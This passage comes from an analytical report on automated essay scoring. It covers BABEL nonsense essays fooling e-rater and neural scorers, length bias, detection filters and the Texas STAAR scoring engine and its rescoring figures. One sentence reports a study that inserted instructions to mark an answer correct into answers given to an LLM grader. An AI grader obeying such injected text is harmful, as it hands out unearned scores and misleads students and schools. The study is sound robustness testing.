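where n is the number of words, v is the number of different words and g is a grammar score from 0 to 1. To get g, a language model corrects each sentence. A sentence that needs changes to fewer than a tenth of its words earns nearly full credit, any other sentence earns nothing, and g is the average. The constant α, also between 0 and 1, sets how little grammar matters.

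A grammatically perfect essay of 300 words, 150 of them distinct, scores about 28.6 before conversion to the rubric's scale. One of 600 words, 250 of them distinct, scores 35.4. If half of the longer essay's sentences fail the grammar check and α is 0.9, its score drops by only 5%, to 33.6, which is still well above the shorter essay's score.

No scored essays go into EASY. The team set α from prior knowledge, with suggestions from the chatbot Claude. These are the QWKs for overall scores:

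| Scorer | Scored essays used for training | ASAP | TOEFL11 | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked for a score | None | 0.252 | 0.395 | 0.141 |
| EASY | None | 0.558 | 0.575 | 0.492 |
| CAnUSe, with Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.580 | 0.681 | 0.600 |
| Best trained model in the comparison | About 4,000 to 10,000 | 0.755 | 0.729 | 0.717 |

EASY's QWK was 69% to 79% of that of the best trained models. On ASAP, it also beat GPT-4o, which had a QWK of 0.509 in Shibata and Miyamura's test when asked directly for a score.

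EASY beat Li and Ng's network, which had 1,535 features and thousands of training essays, on an average that includes trait scores (0.557 to 0.548). Choi and colleagues emphasize this result, but the network was far ahead on overall scores, at 0.698.

CAnUSe, the team's other scorer, does use a language model's judgment of the text. The model compares each essay with 16 others, seeing each pair in both orders, and the essay's provisional score is the share of comparisons it wins. CAnUSe then selects the 10% of essays with the most confident comparisons, spread over the whole score range, and trains a BERT-based network on them. With Llama, CAnUSe's QWK was only 0.02 higher than EASY's on ASAP, but about 0.11 higher on each of the other two collections. With Phi-3, a smaller model, the gain on ASAP was 0.07.

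The best value of α for overall scores was 0.9 on ASAP and 0.4 on ELLIPSE, so grammar mattered much more in the English learners' essays. This fits Li and Ng's warning that a scorer tuned to ASAP may not suit learners' writing.

### Fair sign or shortcut

Length can be a fair sign of quality. The rubric for the letters about computers rewards elaboration, and explaining how computers improve access to entertainment takes more words than just saying that they do. But a scorer that counts words will also reward a student who makes the same point three times, which lengthens the letter without improving the argument.

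One way to separate the two is to control for length statistically. If r(sh) is the correlation between a scorer and the human raters, r(sl) the scorer's correlation with length, and r(hl) the raters' correlation with length, then

partial correlation = (r(sh) − r(sl) × r(hl)) ÷ √((1 − r(sl)²) × (1 − r(hl)²))

A scorer whose scores depended only on length and chance would get 0. For the typical open-weight model in Rangel and Davalos's test, the three correlations were 0.53, 0.42 and 0.73, which gives 0.36. The models therefore detected some quality that length doesn't capture. But the calculation understates how well a good scorer does, because it also removes credit for well-developed ideas that take more words to express.

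The models' correlation with length, 0.42, is much lower than the raters' 0.73. Kucia and colleagues, who saw the same pattern on ASAP 2.0, suggest that their model kept to the rubric's content criteria while raters confused length with quality. But the typical model may simply be less accurate than a rater, not less influenced by length in particular. If a model's scores were noisy copies of the raters' scores, their correlation with length would be about 0.53 × 0.73, or 0.39. On ELLIPSE, the scores from Kucia and colleagues' model had a correlation with length of 0.33, somewhat higher than that of the raters' scores.

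Editing essays gives clearer evidence. If an essay's score rises when researchers add words but no ideas, the scorer is rewarding length or something that comes with it.

### BABEL and the commercial programs

In 2014, Les Perelman and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into a meaningless essay. One of its sentences reads, "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

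Perelman (2020) reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that nonsense essays got high scores from all four programs his group could access: e-rater, LightSide, EASE and a classroom version of Vantage's IntelliMetric. In 2012, Pearson had refused a reporter's request to let Perelman test its program.

The most detailed results come from ETS's paid practice site for the GRE, where e-rater scored 38 BABEL essays. All of them got at least 4 out of 6. Sixteen got a 6, and 14 of those had between 950 and 999 words. *BABEL Generator*, a page on Perelman's website, mentions another essay that got a 0 and a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

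These results make sense given e-rater's features, because BABEL essays have long, rare words, few errors that software can detect, and paragraphs with transitions. EASY would probably reward them too. Good writing can also score badly if it is short. Perelman cites Mark Shermis, who ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early scoring programs, where it got only 2s and 3s.

ETS confirmed the problem on a much larger scale. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 prompts from five test tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The 2016 version, which had new measures of coherence and grammar, lowered many scores to 3 on three of the tasks but changed scores little on the other two. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that even the new scores were much higher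 than the essays deserved.

Neither study shows that a nonsense essay would succeed on the real GRE. The practice site used e-rater alone. In high-stakes tests such as the GRE and TOEFL, ETS has additional human raters score an essay if e-rater's score is far from a human rater's, and typically discards e-rater's score. The results matter more for tests where most essays get only a machine score.

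### Altered essays and neural scorers

Neural scorers learn their own features, so they might not share e-rater's weaknesses. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) gave BABEL essays to four neural scorers and to EASE, all built for ASAP. The last column below shows the average score of these nonsense essays on a scale from 0% (the lowest possible score) to 100% (the highest).

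| Scorer | Computers, 2–12 | Airships, 0–4 | Narrative prompt 8, 0–60 | Average, all eight prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKIPFLOW-LSTM | 6.0 | 1.3 | 21.9 | 34% |
| Taghipour and Ng's network | 7.1 | 1.2 | 33.9 | 45% |
| EASE | 10.0 | 1.2 | 43.1 | 65% |
| Memory network | 8.4 | 3.9 | 40.1 | 81% |
| BERT with hand-made features | 10.8 | 3.8 | 53.0 | 92% |

On prompt 8, where students' stories score about 37 on average, three of the five scorers rated nonsense above a typical story. The BERT scorer did worst, even though its designers had tried to make it catch shuffled paragraphs and off-topic essays. A scorer can evidently agree well with raters on ordinary essays and still fail to recognize nonsense.

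Kabra and colleagues also altered real ASAP essays, changing up to a quarter of the text. Some changes added song lyrics, speeches, encyclopedia sentences or false facts. Others repeated, deleted or shuffled sentences, or introduced grammar mistakes. EASE gave about 82% of the altered essays a higher score than the originals. The memory network raised the scores of about half and lowered the scores of about half. Added text had similar effects whether or not it was relevant to the prompt, and both scorers gave higher scores to about half of the essays with false facts.

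Taghipour and Ng's network seemed to do much better, lowering the scores of about 91% of the essays with added text, by an average of 27% of the score range. But it also lowered scores by 26% for essays with deleted text and by 23% for those with reworded or reordered text. Such similar drops after different changes are suspicious for a network that averages over the whole text. A difference in how the software processed the originals and the altered copies may have caused part of the drops.

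For comparison, 200 people scored a selection of the altered essays:

| Change | People who lowered the score | People who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Added song lyrics | 92% | 3% |
| Grammar mistakes | 91% | 6% |
| Added false facts | 80% | 11% |
| Repeated sentences | 72% | 14% |
| Shuffled sentences | 69% | 15% |

People were clearly better than most of the programs at noticing the damage. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because one group of them saw the original essay and its score first, which strongly hinted that something was wrong with the copy.

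It is harder to tell which words raise the scores. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) estimated how much each word contributed to the scores of BABEL essays. Two neural scorers gave one such essay 22 and 18 out of 30. In the memory network, rare words such as "legerdemain" lowered the score and common ones such as "celebration" raised it, the opposite of what Perelman's account of e-rater would suggest. A neural scorer can therefore overrate nonsense without favoring long words.

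### Filters, and how students really write

Testing companies mostly respond with filters. E-rater has "advisories" that flag an essay if it is off topic, very repetitive, unusually long or short, or too close to the wording of the prompt. In high-stakes tests, flagged essays typically go to a person. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some flags were more consistent than others at picking out essays that e-rater and human raters would score differently.

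Cahill and colleagues built a filter for BABEL essays from e-rater's existing features. It sorted 41,260 test essays into BABEL and student writing without error. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests to check for false alarms. The counts in their full table add up to 90 flagged essays, or about one in 5,000. The abstract gives 76, but that figure covers only one of the five tasks. Human raters had given all but one of the 90 either the lowest score or no valid score.

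Cahill and colleagues also point out that students are unlikely to write like this in a test. Perelman agrees that no student could use BABEL in an exam room, so he calls the filter a solution to a problem that doesn't exist. He is concerned that students can learn to pad their essays and memorize rare words. The filter would probably miss these tactics, which would give teachers a reason to teach bad writing.

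An earlier ETS experiment suggests that rare words alone have little effect on scores. Researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

Some evidence suggests that coaching affects real scores. In 2012, ETS researchers found that e-rater scored test takers from mainland China 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did on one GRE essay task, possibly because the test takers used memorized passages, as on the TOEFL. Such passages are a more realistic threat than BABEL essays, and a gibberish filter would not catch them.

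A broader filter would check whether an essay makes sense. Cahill and colleagues measured how closely the words in each essay were related in meaning. On four tasks, even the most cohesive BABEL essays were only about as cohesive as the least cohesive student essays. On the fifth, which asked test takers to compare two sources, BABEL and student essays overlapped considerably, so a strict limit would have flagged honest students. The researchers also expect essays that mix nonsense with reasonable text to be harder to detect than pure BABEL essays.

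Neural scorers can have filters too. *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) trained one network both to score essays and to detect off-topic, repetitive and machine-generated ones. The network had trouble detecting responses that repeated only a few sentences, because these closely resembled ordinary essays.

### Do recent language models still fall for it?

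Recent tests are more encouraging, although they use short answers instead of essays. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scorer that uses GPT-5 models to look for specific features in an answer and a regression formula to turn them into a score from 1 to 5. Students had described in about 54 words how they would handle a difficult situation, such as a conflict in a group project. The researchers altered 545 answers and scored them again:

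| Version | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| Summary of the situation added | 96 | 3.12 |
| Sentence naming the skill being tested added | 62 | 3.09 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful added | 66 | 3.28 |

Padding had almost no effect on the score, and repetition lowered it. The same kind of repetition had changed the scores of an earlier transformer-based scorer by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. The stock phrase raised the score slightly, perhaps because respect is relevant to the skills on the test. Off-topic answers lost many points. Spelling errors hardly affected the score, even when random changes to 30% of the characters made the text barely legible to a person.

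The scorer's design probably explains some of this. Acuity Insights, where Walsh and Ivan work, built it to ignore writing quality and reward only features such as signs of collaboration. An essay scorer has to judge writing quality, so it must distinguish good prose from prose that only looks good.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) replaced students' short answers with empty phrases such as "I don't know", or with instructions to mark the answer correct. The language model rejected more than 90% of these replacements. That is reassuring for practice exercises, but even a failure rate of a few percent would be serious in a state test if students knew which phrases worked.

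Neither study included a nonsense essay of several hundred words, which would be a harder test than any of these. Surface style still affects the scores language models give. Jadhav and colleagues found that informal wording lowered essay scores even when the models were instructed to ignore it.

### Essays written by AI

Unlike BABEL's nonsense, an essay written by a recent language model usually makes sense, so a high score may be correct. In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), experienced GRE raters scored 200 essays from each of several language models without being told that some of the essays came from AI. The average scores were between 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 6, which the GRE describes as competent to generally thoughtful work. Models from 2024 generally did better than those from 2023.

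*Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (2026) found that trained scorers and language models often gave harmful essays written by language models higher scores than ordinary argumentative essays. The harmful essays' fluent prose may explain some of the difference. The rubric also matters, since a person using the one for the letters about computers could also give a high score to a well-organized letter that argued for something harmful.

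## Automated scoring in state examinations

Texas has used a scoring engine on its STAAR tests since December 2023. Texas had redesigned the tests to include six to seven times as many written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year.

On the spring 2024 reading tests, each student wrote two short answers and an essay, for about 9.7 million responses in all. Cambium Assessment built the scoring engine and also produced the state's technical report on it, so most of the public evidence on the engine's accuracy comes from the company that made it.

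### Training on earlier answers, then on this year's

The engine measures writing quality, such as grammar, spelling and sentence variety, as well as features related to meaning. Cambium first trains it on human-scored answers from field tests, which are trial runs of new questions. According to The Texas Tribune, the state gathered 3,000 responses that people had scored twice.

Before using the engine, Texas tested it by rescoring answers from the spring 2023 tests, which people had already scored. The engine met the state's criteria, according to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a handout from ESC Region 13, a regional agency that supports schools. The trial included a check of five student groups.

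In spring 2024, Cambium added a second round of training. A few days after testing ended, it retrained the engine on some of that spring's answers and rescored every response. Menchaca (2026) reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that state officials stress that the engine, unlike ChatGPT, does not "learn" from one response to the next. That is true during scoring, but the retraining makes a student's final score depend partly on how raters scored other students that spring.

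Slow human scoring limited the retraining. For the grade 10 essay, Cambium had only 2,515 human-scored essays to retrain on, 6% of the random sample that people eventually scored.

To score an essay trait, the engine combines the probabilities from its two models. Suppose they give these chances for a student's conventions score:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
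| Second model | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The reported score is the sum. A sum of 2 can come from 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 2 and 0, so its probability is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39. The same calculation gives 0.33 for a sum of 3. The engine reports the most likely sum, 2, but 3 is almost as likely.

### Which essays people score

A further statistical model uses patterns in these outputs to predict whether the engine's score will match the final human score. The state sends the least certain tenth of responses to people. In spring 2024, both the original and the retrained engine could flag an essay, so the actual share was higher. These are the routes for the 3.2 million essays, calculated from the Texas Education Agency's figures:

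| Reason | Share of essays | Who sets the score |
|---|---|---|
| Blank, a refusal, mostly Spanish, eight words or fewer, mostly repeated, or mostly copied | 10% | Automatic zero |
| Random check | 9% | People |
| Unfamiliar words or unusual scores | 4% | Expert raters |
| Low confidence | 16% | People |
| None of these | 61% | Engine |

Human raters don't see the engine's score, and their score is final. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) also states that people score all the written answers on the Spanish-language tests.

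The random check excludes the automatic zeros, so it can't show whether a person would have given some of those essays a point. An eight-word essay is easy to judge, but one that mostly copies the passage and adds a few original sentences is harder. The copying rule gave about 4% of essays a zero.

The filter for unfamiliar words works well. Experts gave zeros to 97–100% of the responses it caught, depending on the question. Essays with unusual machine scores, such as those where the two models' scores were far apart, received a wide range of scores from experts, so a person needs to score them.

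Low-confidence answers are harder for both the engine and people to score. The table shows average exact agreement in spring 2024. For essays, it compares the scores for each trait before the state adds them up.

| | Random sample | Low-confidence sample |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers: two raters | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Short answers: engine and final human score | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Essay traits: two raters | 66.5% | 54.9% |
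| Essay traits: first model and first rater | 66.5% | 52.3% |
| Essay traits: second model and second rater | 70.6% | 55.2% |

On short answers, the engine does slightly better than a second rater in the random sample and clearly worse in the low-confidence sample, which supports the state's practice of sending low-confidence answers to human raters. The case for doing the same with essays is weaker, because the two models agree with raters about as often as the raters agree with each other, even on low-confidence essays. Human scoring may therefore remove fewer errors from essays than the state expects.

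### Weighing cost against error

Sending more essays to people costs more and removes fewer errors each time. Suppose a school system has 1,000 essays, human scoring costs $3 an essay, and the engine's own cost is negligible. A score is wrong if it differs from the one a large panel of experts would give. The figures are invented:

| Essays, by confidence | Engine's errors | People's errors |
|---|---|---|
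| Lowest 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Next 100 | 35 | 25 |
| Next 100 | 25 | 22 |
| Other 700 | 70 | 70 |

With no human scoring, there are 180 errors. Sending the lowest 100 essays to people costs $300 and removes 20 errors, or $15 for each one. The next 100 cost $30 per error removed, and the 100 after that cost $100. Beyond that point, human scoring removes no errors at all. In general, an essay is worth sending to a person if

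(engine's chance of error − person's chance of error) × cost of a wrong score > cost of human scoring

The harm from a wrong score is hard to measure in dollars, and it is much greater for a student who is one point short of passing. A state could therefore have people score more of the essays near a pass mark, even if the engine assigns them fairly high confidence.

Hand-scoring 100 randomly chosen essays would remove only about three errors, but its purpose is to measure how well the engine scores ordinary essays. The low-confidence essays can't be used for this because they are unusually difficult. They also leave out errors the engine makes with high confidence. For example, it may confidently overrate a well-padded essay if its training scores contained the same error.

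### Daily checks and student groups

During testing, Cambium sends the state daily reports on how many answers have been sent to human scorers and how closely the engine's scores match theirs. In spring 2024, all 24 questions met the state's acceptance criteria on the full random sample. But the engine's total for a trait still differed from the human total by at least two points on 7% to 13% of essays, depending on the trait and grade. These are large errors, since the scale is only 0 to 6 for ideas and 0 to 4 for conventions.

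Average agreement on the essays was similar across student groups. A positive SMD means that the engine scored higher than people:

| Group | QWK, ideas | SMD, ideas | QWK, conventions | SMD, conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.88 | +0.04 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Male | 0.89 | +0.03 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| Black | 0.88 | +0.03 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Latino | 0.88 | +0.03 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| White | 0.87 | +0.02 | 0.82 | −0.03 |
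| Economically disadvantaged | 0.88 | +0.03 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| English learners | 0.87 | +0.04 | 0.82 | +0.01 |

Some differences on individual essays are larger than these averages over eight essays. On conventions in grade 3, the engine scored White students 0.15 standard deviations below the human scores, right at the state's limit, and Latino students 0.08 below. This may be partly because the engine gave the top score to 9% of these essays and human raters gave it to 16%, which lowers the average more in a group with more top scores. On one grade 10 short-answer question, the engine's rate of exact agreement with human scores was too far below the rate between raters for boys and for English learners, although the question passed overall.

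The report has no separate figures for Asian students, whom several other scorers have over- or underrated.

A set of Texas essays with many ratings each, like the set used in research on the TCF, a French language test, would show much more clearly how often the engine and the raters are each wrong.

### The rise in zeros

Zeros on the writing prompts rose sharply in December 2023, the first round scored by computer. According to Menchaca, state officials pointed to causes other than the scoring engine, including the large number of students retaking the exam. The Texas Education Agency offered districts more information on some of the essays.

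Zeros were still common the following spring. According to figures presented in the Austin school district and quoted by the Austin Chronicle, 36% of students statewide got a zero on the essay, as did 48% of those in grade 5. The presenter also reported 846,231 zeros and called this one in six of the state's roughly 5 million students, but many of those students don't take the test. The count is about 37% of the essays in grades 3 to 8, which is consistent with the 36% figure.

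In a statement to NBC DFW, the state blamed a stricter rubric. It said any real attempt used to earn more than a zero, but an off-topic essay now gets a zero even if its grammar is perfect. A zero for ideas also means a zero for conventions, so a weak essay can lose all its points.

The spring 2024 data support the state on this point. In the random sample, people gave more zeros for ideas than the engine did on all eight essay questions. In grade 5, people gave zeros to 47% of the essays and the engine to 38%. So going back to human scoring would probably have produced more zeros among these essays. But the comparison excludes the automatic zeros, and it can't settle what happened in December, when different students took the test.

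Angelica Ramsey, then superintendent in Fort Worth, objected that other tests showed her students making more than a year's progress. The mismatch may be a reason to question the STAAR results, but a harsh rubric could explain it as easily as a faulty scoring engine.

### What the rescoring requests show

Districts can ask for a person to rescore a student's answers. Menchaca's figures for the reading tests show how quickly such requests have grown:

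| Spring | Requests |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 |
| 2025 | 21,620 |
| 2026 | 64,489 |

The state raised more than 13,300 scores after the 2026 reviews, about one for every five requests. Computers had done the original grading for 58% of these, and people for 42%.

Schools chose which answers to send, so 20% is not the error rate for all answers. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), a summary of Menchaca's story, mentions a district that submitted students who were two points short of the next performance level. The state already rescores essays automatically, at no charge, for students who are one point short. Students this close to the next level have the most to gain from a rescore, but their scores aren't necessarily the least accurate.

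The 58% doesn't show that computers are less accurate than people either. That depends on how many of the requests were for computer-graded answers, which the published figures don't include. If each request led to at most one raised score, three possible shares would give these results:

| Share of requests first graded by computer | Computer scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
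| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

The last row uses the engine's share of all final scores in spring 2024. If rescoring requests in 2026 followed that pattern, rescoring raised human scores almost twice as often as computer scores. This would not prove that the engine was better, since the state sends the hardest answers to human scorers.

A raised score may also reflect ordinary disagreement. In the 2024 random sample, the engine's total for ideas differed from the human total on 46% of essays, but its average was close to the human average, so human raters would have given a higher ideas score to somewhat more than a fifth of the essays. The comparison is rough because requests can also involve short answers, whose scores change less often. Still, a success rate of one in five is not surprising, and it doesn't show that schools were especially good at finding bad scores.

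The success rate also seems to have fallen. From 2025 to 2026, the number of requests tripled but the number of raised scores only doubled, so the 2025 rate must have been about 30%. Districts may now be sending more answers that have little chance of a higher score.

State officials can cite a much smaller figure, since rescoring changed the scores of less than 0.5% of the open-ended reading responses. But this isn't an error rate either, because nobody rescored most of the other responses.

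In September 2026, a separate review of a whole set of exams raised about 27,200 students' scores, or 1.7% of the exams reviewed, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The engine had graded none of these answers, which were typed words, phrases or numbers. The state might, for example, decide to accept "ferst" for "first".

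### Cost and trust

The state's main argument for the engine is cost. Jake Kobersky, a spokesman for the agency, told Menchaca that scoring essays by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. About 3.2 million students take the reading tests, so the extra cost would be roughly $5 to $6 per student.

Districts bear some costs that this figure leaves out. They pay $50 for each rescored test unless the score changes. If they paid that fee for every unsuccessful request in 2026, the total was about $2.6 million. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram cites a report that Arlington's school district spent over $200,000 to have more than 4,000 tests rescored. A quarter of the grade 3 to 8 results it had received by then had gone up. A district with less money, or less knowledge of the process, may not request rescores that would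 have raised its students' scores.

Dallas submitted more than 5,100 tests for rescoring in 2026, and 34% came back with higher scores. The district estimated that requested and automatic rescores together helped five of its schools earn better state ratings. Several years of failing ratings can lead the state to replace a district's elected school board.

*Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (Longview News-Journal, 2025) reports that new scores arrive weeks after school ends, and in the meantime some students believe they have failed and may need a remedial class.

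Rachel White, who studies education policy at the University of Texas at Austin, sees the rise in rescoring requests as a sign of "a bit of a trust problem", whether a person or a machine gave the score. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the rise to districts learning that they can ask. Both explanations are plausible, and the number of requests isn't enough to tell which is right. The state could get better evidence by having people rescore a random sample of the answers in those requests, including both computer-graded and human-graded ones, without telling the raters which were which.
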